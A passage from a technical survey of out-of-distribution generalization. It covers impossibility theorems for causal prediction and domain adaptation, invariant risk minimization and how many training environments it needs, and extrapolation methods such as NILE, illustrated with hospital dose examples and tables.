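The training regression function fails because a patient who receives a dose of 2 in the test hospital would have received 4 in training, and so is more severely ill than a training patient who received 2. The causal function does not use the dose as a sign of severity, so it misses information that is still available.

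Because f is identified, the analyst can separate the effect of the dose from the noise. Because the intervention preserves confounding, the analyst can compute the new dose from quantities known from the training data. The support condition ensures that the calculation evaluates f only where it is known. If the test hospital doubled the doses instead, the patient with a dose of 3 would receive 6, and the analyst could not complete the calculation because f is unknown at 6.

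If the set contains an intervention that removes confounding, the proof is shorter and does not use the test distributions. As the first section explained, the causal function is then minimax whatever the other interventions are. This is true in each of the equivalent models, and they all have the same f at every value X can take in the test environments. Suppose the analyst above must also prepare for a hospital that assigns doses between 0 and 4 at random. The predictor x² is then minimax, with a robust risk of 2.33.

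The function f must be identified at every point of the support, including points that have probability zero in training. Christiansen and colleagues note that this matters when an intervention sets X to a single value. If the training distribution of doses has a density, a dose of exactly 2.7 has probability zero, so the analyst needs an assumption such as continuity to obtain f(2.7) from nearby doses.

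The premise that f is identified is sufficient but not necessary. Anchor regression does not need it in linear models. It is also unnecessary if Z is a hospital label and the test patients come from hospitals in the training data, because the analyst has then observed every test distribution and can minimise the largest error over them without knowing anything about causes.

### When test covariates leave the support

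Suppose the analyst assumes only that f is continuous, and that the test interventions can move X into a region outside the training support. Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalization then fails, even if f is identified on the support and the interventions are well-behaved. For every predictor h and every bound c, some model that fits the training distribution gives h a regret of at least c.

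The construction is simple. Choose an open set B in the uncovered region that X enters with probability p > 0 under one of the test interventions. Keep every part of the true model except f, and replace f by a continuous function f̃ with

f̃(x) = f(x) on the training support,
f̃(x) = h(x) + γ on B.

A little distance between B and the support leaves room to join the two parts continuously. The new model produces the same training distribution because X never enters B in training. In the test environment, however, h misses Y by γ + ξ whenever X lies in B. Its expected squared error is therefore at least

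pγ² − 2γ√(p E[ξ²]),

which grows without limit as γ grows. The new causal function f̃ has a risk of only E[ξ²] in the same model, so the regret of h grows without limit too.

A value can lie outside the support without being extreme. If training hospitals gave doses between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, a dose of 5 is outside the support, and the construction applies to it too. With several covariates, the relevant support is that of their joint distribution. Training data may contain every dose from 0 to 4 and every age from 20 to 90, but no patient over 80 with a dose above 3. A test hospital that treats such patients extends the support, even if each dose and each age appears in the training data. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of covariates. Twenty yes-or-no covariates have 1,048,576 combinations, more than twice the number of patients in the nine intensive care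 databases of the first section.

Christiansen and colleagues interpret data augmentation in image classification as a way to enlarge the support. Rotating or cropping the training images creates new values of X. The analyst can keep the old labels because they know from outside the data that a rotation does not change what the picture shows.

The unlimited regret depends on allowing f to be any continuous function, including ones no physician would take seriously. For example, the function in the proof may follow the true dose response up to a dose of 4 and then jump steeply to a value thousands of units away, only because the predictor gives a different value there.

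Non-identification requires much less. In the dose example, suppose the analyst considers only two functions, both equal to x² up to a dose of 4. At higher doses, one continues as x² and the other stays at 16 because the drug has reached its full effect. Both models fit the training data perfectly. If a test hospital gives everyone a dose of 6, the mean outcome is 36 under the first model and 16 under the second. The best compromise is to predict 26, which has a regret of 100 under either model, many times the noise variance of 2.33. At a dose of 4.5, the two functions differ by 4.25, and the best compromise has a regret of about 4.5.

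Smoothness alone does not remove the problem, because even infinitely differentiable functions can agree on an interval and differ by any amount beyond it. To limit the regret, the analyst needs a quantitative restriction, such as a bound on the slope of f, or a rule that determines how f continues outside the support. The theorem shows that such a restriction must come from outside the training data, because even a perfect fit to unlimited data on the support does not test the predictor elsewhere.

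### When an exogenous variable takes an unseen value

Analysts often describe test environments by their circumstances rather than the covariate values they will produce. For example, they may know that a drug's price will rise above anything in the training data, but not how clinicians will respond. In the model, the price rise is an intervention that sets Z to a new value z, after which X = g(z) + η.

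Christiansen and colleagues show that generalization fails even when f is linear, if g may be any continuous function. They assume that the set of test values of Z is bounded, that part of it (with non-empty interior) lies outside the training support of Z, and that there is hidden confounding, in the sense that η and ξ are correlated. Every predictor except f can then have arbitrarily large regret.

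This time the construction changes g and keeps f fixed. The alternative function g̃ equals g at all training values of Z, so the training distribution stays the same. At some unseen value of Z, g̃ moves one covariate by a very large amount n. If a predictor's coefficient for that covariate differs from the causal one by d, its expected squared error contains the term d²n². The causal function's error does not contain this term, but the causal function is not minimax either, because X moves by a limited amount in each of these models and a predictor that makes some use of the confounding has a lower robust risk.

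In the one-covariate example from the first section, the causal slope is 1, η and ξ have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8. Let g(Z) = Z for the training values of Z, which lie between −1 and 1, and let test values lie between −2 and 2. If m is the largest value of |g(Z)| in the test environments, the minimax slope is 1 + 0.8/(m² + 1). An analyst who assumes that g stays linear beyond the training range expects m = 2 and chooses a slope of 1.16.

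| True value of m | Minimax slope | Regret of slope 1.16 | Regret of the causal slope, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.16 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1.008 | 2.3 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 1.0001 | 256 | 0.0001 |

All four rows are compatible with the same training data. Since m is at least 1, the causal slope's regret never exceeds 0.32, while the regret of slope 1.16 has no upper limit.

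This does not contradict the theorem about linear models, because the two results describe the test set differently. If the analyst knows directly that the shift in X has a second moment of at most 4, the slope 1.16 is minimax in every equivalent model. In the table, the analyst knows only the range of Z, and the unknown function g determines which shifts in X this range allows.

Anchor regression avoids this difficulty by assuming that Z acts linearly, so that the training data show how far any value of Z moves the covariates. Christiansen and colleagues say their result partly explains why extending anchor regression to nonlinear settings requires strong assumptions. If Z is a hospital label, there is no curve to extrapolate, because a hospital absent from the training data is a new category and its label contains no information about how it will move X. It may well move X outside the training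 support, in which case the earlier impossibility result applies.

### When the confounder enters the covariates in a new way

Generalization can fail even if the analyst knows f everywhere and the test covariates never leave the support. Christiansen and colleagues prove this for the class of models

H = σε_H,
X = γZ + ε_X + H/σ,
Y = βX + ε_Y + H/σ,

where σ is any positive number and all the noise variables are independent with mean zero. Let them also have variance 1 here. If γ is not zero, Z identifies β. But the training distribution contains no information about σ, because H affects X and Y only through H/σ, which equals ε_H whatever σ is.

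Suppose that H is a severity score on a scale that the training data do not record. A new protocol sets the dose in proportion to the score, so that

X := iH

for some positive number i. Substituting H = X/i in the equation for Y gives

Y = (β + 1/(iσ))X + ε_Y.

The best slope in the test environment is therefore β + 1/(iσ). It depends on σ, and over all the models that fit the training data it takes every value above β. (The test distribution that Christiansen and colleagues display after their proposition does not match these assignments, but their proof uses the assignments and is unaffected.)

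With β = 1 and i = 1, the best slope is 11 if σ = 0.1, 2 if σ = 1 and 1.1 if σ = 10. A predictor with slope b has an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − (b − 1)σ)², and the lowest attainable value is 1. Slope 2 has no regret if σ = 1, but a regret of 81 if σ = 10. The causal slope has a regret of 1 for every σ, and any other slope can have arbitrarily large regret, so no predictor meets the definition of generalization for a tolerance below 1.

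The protocol is neither confounding-preserving nor confounding-removing. In training, the analyst can learn the combined term η = ε_X + ε_H, but the protocol separates H from the rest of η and rescales it. Recording the severity score in training would help because it would reveal σ, but adding patients or hospitals or using a better instrument would not.

Adding a test environment can restore generalization. Suppose the analyst must also prepare for a hospital that assigns doses at random. The set of test environments is now well-behaved, and the causal slope is minimax for every σ, although the analyst still cannot determine what will happen under the protocol. The larger set makes the minimax predictor easier to identify, but it weakens the guarantee by raising the smallest attainable robust risk from 1 to 2.

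The impossibility results differ in whether an analyst can still bound the regret. If f is known wherever the test covariates may fall, its risk under interventions on X or Z is E[ξ²] in every test environment, so its regret is at most E[ξ²]. The analyst can then fall back on f, even though the minimax predictor remains unknown. If the test covariates can leave the training support and f may be any continuous function, no predictor has bounded regret.

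### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Machine learning researchers reached related conclusions earlier, without causal models. In domain adaptation, a learner receives labelled examples from a source distribution and unlabelled examples from a target distribution, and must predict the target labels. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, examine when any learner can succeed at this. They consider labels of 0 or 1 and compare the learner's error rate on the target with that of the best classifier in a given class. They study three assumptions:

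- Covariate shift: the probability of each label given X is the same in the source and the target.
- Similar covariates: the source and target distributions of X assign similar probabilities to every set on which two classifiers in the class disagree.
- A jointly good classifier: some classifier in the class has a low error on both distributions.

Covariate shift holds if there is no hidden confounding and the two distributions differ only through interventions on X. These theorems therefore assume much of what the causal theorems have to prove.

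Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift is not sufficient even when combined with either of the other two assumptions. Their example for similar covariates uses a fine grid of points between 0 and 1. The source distribution is uniform over the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target distribution is uniform over the even-numbered points. The classifiers are thresholds, which assign label 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Any two thresholds disagree on an interval, and every interval has almost the same probability under both distributions. But the even points could all have label 0 or all have label 1, and the source labels are compatible with both. Covariate shift holds in either case, because no point belongs to both supports. Whatever the learner predicts, its target error rates under the two labellings add up to 1. Therefore, for every learner and every pair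 of sample sizes, one of the labellings gives an error of at least one half with probability at least one half.

As in the theorem about continuous functions, the argument uses two labellings that agree on the training support and disagree outside it. Here the learner also has unlabelled target examples, which show exactly where the test points fall but not their labels.

A second construction shows why the existence of a jointly good classifier is not enough. Let the source covariates be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. Above 0.9, the source contains only odd grid points, and the target consists of the even grid points there. If the even points have label 1, the threshold at 1, which predicts 1 everywhere, has no error on the target and an error of about 0.2 on the source. If they have label 0, the threshold at 0.7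 has no error on the target and an error of about 0.1 on the source. Narrower intervals make these source errors arbitrarily small. A good classifier exists in either case, but the data do not show which one. Similarly, each of several equivalent causal models can have an excellent predictor even if no single predictor is good in all of them.

Reweighting, a common method for such problems, gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target examples. Ben-David and colleagues give two tasks in which the learner receives the same kind of data, but reweighting succeeds in one and fails in the other. In both, the source covariates are uniform between 0 and 1, again with label 0 only between 0.7 and 0.9, and the target covariates are uniform between 0.9 and 1. Reweighting concentrates on the source examples above 0.9 and predicts label 1 throughout the target. Without reweighting, the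 best threshold on the source is 0.7, which predicts label 0 throughout the target. In the first task the target labels are all 1, so reweighting has an error rate near 0 and the unweighted method has an error rate near 1. In the second task the target labels are all 0, and the results are reversed. Covariate shift holds only in the first task, so reweighting is right if the analyst can rely on that assumption. The target support lies inside the source support in both tasks, so this condition does not distinguish them.

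Ben-David and colleagues point out that the learner in the constructions with odd and even points still fails if every missing point is given a very small probability in the source, which makes the supports coincide. If the even points have a total probability of one in a million in the source, a sample of 10,000 labelled examples has only about a 1% chance of containing any of them. Under covariate shift, unlimited labelled data would determine all the even labels, so identification no longer fails. The remaining problem is sample size, because for any given number of examples there is a probability small enough to make the learner fail.

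Besides identification, the domain adaptation theorems require a single sample size that works for every pair of distributions satisfying the assumptions. A learner can fail to meet this requirement even when identification holds. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that under covariate shift, the total number of examples the learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible covariate values grows. This is true even with very strong assumptions about how the source and target are related, and with a small class that contains a correct classifier for the target.

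They also find settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target examples, which are often much cheaper. The number of labelled source examples then depends only on the complexity of the class, as in learning without a change of distribution. So unlabelled target data can reduce the need for labels, but only under assumptions that connect the target labels to the source.

Two of the three assumptions in the 2010 theorems, similar covariates and a jointly good classifier, are together sufficient even for a learner that simply minimises its error on the source. Under these assumptions, the source and target error rates of any classifier in the class differ by no more than the sum of the two quantities that the assumptions keep small. This guarantee does not require overlapping supports. If one threshold is known to be nearly correct for both the odd and the even points, the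 source labels are enough to find a good classifier for the target, because this assumption about the class provides information about unseen points that continuity alone could not.

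## Learned features: how many training environments are needed

The theorems so far assume that the analyst observes the covariates that shift. With images, the raw inputs are pixels, and the predictor has to find useful covariates in them. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give the example of telling cows from camels. If most training photographs show cows on grass and camels in deserts, a neural network may learn to classify the background and misclassify a cow on a beach. Photographs from several countries can help, because each animal's typical background varies between countries but its body shape does not. Several papers from 2020 and 2021 studied how many such environments a learner needs.

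### Invariant risk minimization

Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019. It splits a predictor into a featurizer Φ, which computes features from the input, and a final predictor w, which turns the features into a prediction. The aim is to find features for which the same final predictor is optimal in every training environment:

minimise over Φ and w: the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments
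subject to: in every training environment e, no other final predictor has a smaller R_e on the features Φ.

R_e is the expected loss in environment e. For squared and logistic loss, Kamath and colleagues show that the constraint holds exactly when E_e[Y | Φ(X) = z] is the same in all environments where z occurs. A feature that detects grass violates the constraint if a picture with grass shows a cow with probability 0.9 in one country and 0.6 in another.

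This problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues also proposed a practical version. It uses a linear final predictor and replaces the constraint with a penalty, λ times the squared gradient of R_e with respect to w. The usual baseline is ordinary risk minimization, which minimizes the average training loss without any constraint.

### The count in the linear case

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM for classification. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1, and two groups of hidden features depend on it:

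z_c ~ N(yμ_c, σ_c²I),  z_e ~ N(yμ_e, σ_e²I),  x = f(z_c, z_e).

The learner sees only x and y. Given the label, the invariant features z_c have the same distribution in every environment, while the mean μ_e and variance σ_e² of the d_e environmental features change. The function f loses no information, so the features can in principle be recovered from x.

Because the test environment may have any μ_e, the minimax predictor uses z_c alone, with weights 2μ_c/σ_c². Its error is the same in every environment. No predictor can do better in the worst case, because z_e carries no information about the label in an environment with μ_e = 0.

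For linear f, linear featurizers and unlimited data, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that IRM finds the minimax predictor if there are at least d_e + 1 training environments, apart from degenerate cases. With d_e environments or fewer, and linearly independent means, some featurizer that uses z_e satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the minimax predictor, so it scores better on IRM's objective.

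To construct such a featurizer, look for a direction p of length 1 and a number c with

pᵀμ_e = cσ_e² in every training environment.

Given the label y, the feature s = pᵀz_e has mean ycσ_e² and variance σ_e². The best weight on s is twice the ratio of the mean to the variance, which is 2c in every environment. Before scaling, p and c contain d_e + 1 unknowns, and each environment contributes one equation. A non-zero solution therefore always exists with d_e or fewer environments, but generally not with d_e + 1.

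Suppose, in a made-up example, that there is one invariant feature with μ_c = 1 and two environmental features. All variances are 1, and both labels are equally likely. The two training environments have environmental means μ₁ = (2, 0) and μ₂ = (0, 2). The feature s is the sum of the environmental features divided by √2, which has the same distribution given the label in both environments. The test environment has environmental mean (−2, 0), which is −μ₁.

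| Features used | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84% | 84% |
| Invariant feature and s | 96% | 28% |
| s alone | 92% | 8% |

IRM and ordinary risk minimization with a linear classifier both choose the predictor in the middle row, so IRM gains nothing here. The bottom row illustrates another of the theorems. If s is informative enough, a predictor that ignores the invariant features can satisfy the constraint and beat the minimax predictor in training.

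A third environment with mean (1, 2) would exclude s, because the best weight on s there is 4.24 instead of 2.83. A third environment with mean (1, 1) would not exclude s, because that mean is the average of the first two. The theorem does not cover such degenerate cases.

Rosenfeld and colleagues checked the threshold in a simulation with three invariant and six environmental features. When they reversed the environmental means at test time, IRM did about as badly as ordinary risk minimization with up to six training environments and much better with seven or more. They found the optimization unstable and had to tune λ and the learning rate carefully.

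Arjovsky and colleagues gave an earlier count of roughly d − r + d/r environments, where d is the dimension of the input and r is the number of learned features. In the simulated setting, this would be nine environments. Their result does not cover cases with fewer environments.

### What the count has to do with the training shift span

The number d_e + 1 follows from the span condition for linear models, which requires one reference environment plus one mean shift for each of the d_e environmental directions.

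In the example, the two training means differ only in the direction (1, −1). Since s has the same distribution given the label in both environments, a model in which s is a second invariant feature fits the training data perfectly. This model's minimax predictor uses s and has an accuracy of 96%, while the original model's minimax predictor does not use s. The two models are observationally equivalent, so no method could tell from these data which is correct.

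If the test means stay on the line through μ₁ and μ₂, as (5, −3) does, the distribution of s does not change. The predictor with 96% accuracy is then minimax in both models, and two environments are enough. The requirement of d_e + 1 environments comes from allowing test shifts in every environmental direction.

When the variances also differ between environments, the data contain more information than IRM uses. IRM's constraint applies only to the best weights, which depend on the ratio of mean to variance, and p can keep this ratio constant even if both the mean and the variance of s change. The need for d_e + 1 environments is then a limitation of IRM, and other methods can succeed with fewer.

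### Methods that need fewer environments

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) estimate the environmental directions before fitting a classifier in *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery*. If x = Az_c + Bz_e, the mean input for label 1 in environment e is Aμ_c + Bμ_e. The difference between the means for environments e and e′ is B(μ_e − μ_e′), which lies only in environmental directions. Their algorithm, ISR-Mean, finds these directions by principal component analysis, projects them out and fits an ordinary classifier to what remains. It still needs d_e + 1 environments, but avoids IRM's difficult optimisation problem.

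A variant called ISR-Cov needs only two training environments. Given the label, the covariance matrix of the inputs is σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_e²BBᵀ, so the difference between two environments' covariance matrices is a multiple of BBᵀ, whose range contains every environmental direction. This requires the variances of all environmental features to change together. If the variance of only one feature changed, the method would find only that feature's direction.

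With more than two classes, each environment can contribute several directions. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) shows that about d_e/k + 1 environments suffice for k classes and d_e environmental features. With 60 environmental features and ten classes, this is seven environments instead of 61. This reduction depends on the means of different classes moving in different directions. For regression, the method again needs d_e + 1 environments.

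Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, reduce the number of training environments needed to the order of log d_e by assuming that the covariance matrices of the environmental features vary at random. Each matrix is the sum of an arbitrary bounded part and an independent random part. In each round, the algorithm takes training environments it has not yet used and keeps the largest set of feature directions whose second moments, given the label, match across them. An environmental direction may match by coincidence in one round, but is unlikely to match again in new environments. Each round therefore removes at least about half of the remaining environmental directions and, with high probability, no invariant ones.

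Under the same assumption, Chen and colleagues prove that IRM and ordinary risk minimization can still fail with d_e environments or fewer. They also mention a simple algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but consider it too dependent on the exact model to be useful. The random covariances therefore contain enough information to avoid needing a number of environments that grows linearly with d_e, but only methods that compare covariances can use it.

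*GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) replaces some of the environments with invariant pairs, such as two photographs of the same bird against different backgrounds. The difference between the two photographs' features shows a direction that the predictor should ignore. GRIT estimates these directions from many pairs, projects them out and then fits the predictor. In the made-up example, two noiseless pairs would suffice if their differences pointed in different environmental directions, even if all the photographs came from one environment. The pairs add information because the analyst knows that both members of a pair show the same thing.

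The pairs must still span all the unstable directions, so even a thousand pairs that vary only the background cannot identify other misleading features. In experiments with images of cars, Bai and colleagues achieved higher worst-group accuracy by combining pairs that varied the background with pairs that varied an object next to the car than by using either type alone. With noisy pairs, their bound on the error from estimating the directions is roughly proportional to √(d/k) for d features and k pairs. This error is larger when the noise is strong compared with the variation in the least covered direction.

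### Nonlinear features

With nonlinear f and nonlinear featurizers, having more than d_e environments no longer guarantees that IRM succeeds. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a featurizer using a ball around the mean of z_e for each label in each training environment. If z_e falls inside a ball, the featurizer outputs only z_c, and the prediction matches that of the minimax predictor. Outside the balls, it outputs z_e as well, and the prediction matches that of ordinary risk minimization.

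Suppose there are 1,000 environmental features, each with variance 1. A typical training point then lies about 32 units from its mean. By the bound in the theorem, balls with a radius of 39 contain all but about 2 in 10¹⁵ training points. The penalty in the practical version of IRM is therefore almost zero, although the predictor is not invariant. The extra features also reduce the loss on the few points outside the balls, so the penalised objective may prefer this predictor to the minimax one. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that telling the two predictors apart would take a number of samples that grows exponentially with d_e.

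If the mean of a test environment is 50 units from the centre of every ball, almost no test point falls inside one, and the predictor behaves like one trained by ordinary risk minimization. If the environmental features are also correlated with the label in the opposite direction from training, the error rate can exceed 97%. This part of the theorem assumes that the reversal is strong enough and that an ordinary classifier works reasonably well in every training environment.

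As with the continuous functions of the previous section, two predictors agree on the training data and disagree elsewhere. Here, however, the training and test distributions have the same support, because Gaussian features have positive density everywhere. The problem resembles Ben-David and colleagues' example when the missing grid points are given a tiny probability. The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and is nearly optimal for the penalised objective, but not that training a neural network will find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM is reliable only if the training environments approximately cover the space of possible environments, and that ordinary risk minimization should then do just as well.

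### Solutions that satisfy the practical condition without being invariant

Kamath and colleagues show that IRM with a linear final predictor can fail however many environments there are. Their example has two inputs, X₁ for the shape of a handwritten digit and X₂ for its colour, each equal to 1 or −1. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ differs from Y with probability 0.1 in every environment, while X₂ differs from Y with a probability β that varies between environments.

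A linear final predictor can only rescale the feature Φ. For squared error, the condition is therefore E[(Φ − Y)Φ] = 0, which means that rescaling does not help. Let Φ be a if both inputs are 1, b if X₁ = 1 and X₂ = −1, and the negative of these values for the opposite inputs. The condition becomes

(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

Both sides are linear in β, so any a and b that satisfy the equation in two environments satisfy it in all of them. There are four solutions. One is zero, and another, a = b = 0.8, uses only the shape. In the other two, a and b are 0.96 and 0.29, in either order, and the prediction depends on the colour as well. Training environments with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25 lead to the following losses (half the mean squared error):

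| Predictor | β = 0.2 | β = 0.25 | Test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk minimization | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only (full IRM) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a linear final predictor | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear version selects a = 0.96 and b = 0.29 because this solution has the lowest training loss of the four. It does worse in the test environment than ordinary risk minimization. The feature is not invariant, because when both inputs are 1, the mean of Y is 0.95 at β = 0.2 and 0 at β = 0.9. Adding any number of environments with β below 0.28 does not change the selection.

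Full IRM, which allows any final predictor, excludes this solution. Kamath and colleagues consider a family of environments with finitely many inputs and labels, where the probabilities are analytic functions of the family's parameters. They prove that almost any two training environments are enough to identify all the predictors that are invariant over the whole family. Two can be enough because there are only finitely many ways to group the inputs, whereas the direction p in the Gaussian model could be adjusted continuously to fit the training environments. If the probabilities are merely continuous, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the probabilities can follow a different pattern outside the training range.

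Even a correct list of invariant predictors may not determine which one is minimax. In another of their examples, both 0.3X₁ and 0.3X₂ are invariant. The loss of 0.3X₁ is 0.47 in every environment, while that of 0.3X₂ is 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ ranges from −1/6 to 1/3 across environments. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects 0.3X₂, but 0.3X₁ has the smaller worst-case loss.

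Overlap between environments also matters, because the condition compares only feature values that occur in more than one environment. If two environments share almost no inputs, a featurizer can give each its own feature values, and the condition excludes very little. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared how much data IRM and ordinary risk minimization need. According to Kamath and colleagues, Ahuja and colleagues argue that IRM can have an advantage only if the supports of the environments overlap substantially.

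Even with linearity, classification can require coverage. Suppose the label is the sign of z₁ + z₂, without noise, and in every training example z₁ and z₂ are both between 1 and 2 or both between −2 and −1. The sign of z₁ + 3z₂ then fits the training data equally well, but the two rules disagree at (2, −1). If the learner observed the value of z₁ + z₂ instead of its sign, the same inputs would determine both coefficients. This problem does not arise for the invariant features in the Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, because their density is positive everywhere.

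### Environments drawn at random

The number of training environments needed changes if the test environment comes from the same population as the training environments and the predictor is allowed to fail in a small share of that population. Suppose an analyst fixes a predictor in advance and it meets some standard in each of 60 randomly chosen hospitals. If it failed in 5% or more of all hospitals, the chance of this result would be at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. This bound holds without any assumption about the directions or support of the shifts.

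The problem is harder when the analyst chooses the predictor after seeing the 60 hospitals, because some candidate may do well in all of them by luck. Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025), in *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, study this problem for predictors that output a set of possible labels. For every label, when that label is the true one, the set must omit it with probability below γ. A set containing every label always meets this requirement, so they also try to keep the sets small.

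They adapt the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of predictors is, from single data points to whole environments. The adapted dimension is the largest number of environments for which the class can produce every pattern of success and failure. If it is finite, then with enough training environments, the failure rate in training reliably approximates the failure rate in the population for every predictor in the class at once. The number of environments needed depends on the dimension.

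For linear predictors with one covariate, the dimension is at most twice the number of labels. With two or more covariates, it is infinite, so no number of random environments gives this guarantee for every population. Drawing environments at random therefore does not remove the need for assumptions about how they differ.

Tsibulsky and colleagues restore the guarantee by assuming that the covariates are Gaussian given the label, with a covariance matrix that is the same in all environments up to a scale factor. For d covariates and L labels, the number of training environments is then of the order of

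L²(d + log(L/δ))/ε².

With probability at least 1 − δ, every linear predictor that meets the standard in all the training environments fails in at most a fraction ε of the population of environments. With two labels, ten covariates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, about 5,500 training environments are enough for this guarantee, ignoring constant factors. Like the count for IRM, this number grows linearly with the dimension. The training means do not have to cover every direction, because the guarantee allows failure in rare environments.

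Their method, SET-COVER, minimises the average size of the sets while meeting the standard in each training environment. They compared it with ordinary risk minimisation and with a conformal method, which includes a label if its score passes the threshold of at least one training environment. The table gives the share of unseen environments in which each method found at least 90% of the examples of every label, with the median of the average set sizes in brackets.

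| Data | Ordinary risk minimization | SET-COVER | Conformal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour scans, by patient | 63% (1.00) | 71% (1.05) | 93% (1.79) |
| Satellite images, by area and year | 8% (1.00) | 72% (1.10) | 43% (1.17) |
| Wildlife photographs, by camera location | 71% (1.00) | 82% (1.01) | 86% (2.00) |

The conformal method's high share for tumour scans is less useful than it looks, because it often outputs both possible labels. SET-COVER keeps the sets small but misses the standard in 18% to 29% of the new environments. These experiments use neural networks and real images, so the Gaussian theorem does not apply to them.

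All these environments came from the same datasets as the training environments. A guarantee of this kind does not cover a hospital that adopts a new treatment policy next year, because that hospital is not a random draw from today's hospitals.

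## Restoring identification by restricting the outcome function or the confounding

Hospitals cannot supply data on a policy that none of them has adopted, so an analyst may have to replace the missing environments with assumptions. An assumption restores identification if all the models that satisfy it and fit the training data share a minimax predictor. Some assumptions limit how the outcome can depend on the covariates, and others limit the hidden confounding. Training data can contradict some of these assumptions but never fully confirm them, because the models that must be excluded to restore identification fit the data equally well.

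### Functions fixed by their values on the support

If the causal function f can be any continuous function, generalization to new covariate values fails, because two continuous functions can agree on the training support and differ elsewhere. Christiansen and colleagues rule this out by requiring that any two functions in the class of causal functions that agree on the training support agree everywhere. If the data also identify f on the support, generalization holds for every well-behaved set of interventions on the covariates X, even when the new values lie far outside the support.

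In the dose example, the analyst knew f only between 0 and 4, so could not predict the outcome of a patient with ξ = 2 at a dose of 6. An analyst who knows that f is a quadratic polynomial can work out f(6) = 36 from its values between 0 and 4, and so predict an outcome of 38.

Quadratic polynomials are an example of a fixed-basis class, which contains all functions of the form

f(x) = c₁ν₁(x) + … + c_kν_k(x)

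for known functions ν₁, …, ν_k. Write ν(X) for the vector of their values. The class satisfies the condition if the matrix E[ν(X)ν(X)ᵀ] is invertible. To see why, let c be the difference between the coefficient vectors of two functions that agree on the support. Then cᵀE[ν(X)ν(X)ᵀ]c = E[(cᵀν(X))²] = 0, so c must be zero.

A second class contains the differentiable functions that can have any smooth shape inside the support but continue linearly outside it, with the value and slope they have at the nearest support point. This class also contains a function equal to x² between 0 and 4, but its value at 6 is 16 + 8·2 = 32 instead of 36. Both classes restore identification but lead to different predictors. The training data can refute the quadratic class if f is visibly not quadratic between 0 and 4, but they contain no evidence about the linear continuation.

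Even a correct function class may be of little use with finite data. Suppose an estimated polynomial is within 0.01 of the true one at every dose between 0 and 4. At a dose of 6, the error can be as large as 0.07 if both polynomials are quadratic, and about 2,600 if both have degree 10.

### NILE: a nonlinear method with linear continuation

Christiansen and colleagues built a method called NILE (Nonlinear Intervention-robust Linear Extrapolator) on the second class. It needs an exogenous variable Z that affects Y only through X, and they implemented it for a single covariate. It proceeds as follows:

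1. Take the smallest and largest observed values of X. Between them, represent f as a weighted sum of k spline functions, which are smooth piecewise cubic curves.
2. Apply k spline functions to Z as well. Identifying k weights takes at least k exogenous variables, and these transformations of Z serve that purpose.
3. Choose the weights of f to minimise the sum of squared residuals, plus λ times the sum of squares of the part of the residuals that Z predicts, plus a penalty on the curvature of f.
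4. Set the smoothing parameters by cross-validation. Then find the smallest λ at which a statistical test at the 5% level no longer detects a relation between Z and the residuals. Multiply the curvature penalty by 1 + λ and fit again.
5. Continue the fitted curve as a straight line beyond the smallest and largest observed values.

Without the curvature penalty, the objective in step 3 is the anchor regression objective with a weight of 1 + λ. Anchor regression keeps this weight fixed to protect against shifts of a limited size, while NILE lets λ grow with the sample size to find the causal function. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the regret tends to zero if the true function belongs to the assumed class, Z carries enough information about X, the test covariates have bounded variance and at least one test intervention removes confounding. The proof covers a version in which the analyst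 fixes the interval and the smoothing parameters in advance.

In their simulations, each training set had 200 observations from the model

X = aZ + bH + cε_X,  Y = f(X) + 0.3H + 0.2ε_Y,

where Z, H and the two noise variables were uniform between −1 and 1 and a² + b² + c² = 1. Test interventions set X to fixed values as far out as ±2. The lowest attainable worst-case risk was the variance of the outcome noise, 0.043. Without confounding (b = 0), the average λ was 0.015, and NILE gave almost the same predictions as ordinary regression with linear continuation. At two increasing levels of confounding, the average λ rose to 2.4 and 5.1. Ordinary regression was then biased, and a standard nonparametric instrumental variables method did slightly better than NILE inside the training range but worse under strong interventions. When Z had no influence on X, NILE again reduced to ordinary regression.

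The causal functions in these simulations were linear outside the middle 90% of the training covariates, which favours NILE. Christiansen and colleagues therefore also tried functions that curve outside that range, with second derivatives of up to 4. Performance fell as the curvature increased, although linear continuation remained better than the alternatives. With a second derivative of 4, a function is 2 units away from its straight continuation after one unit of X. This adds 4 to the expected squared error, almost a hundred times the noise variance.

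### Bounding the slope

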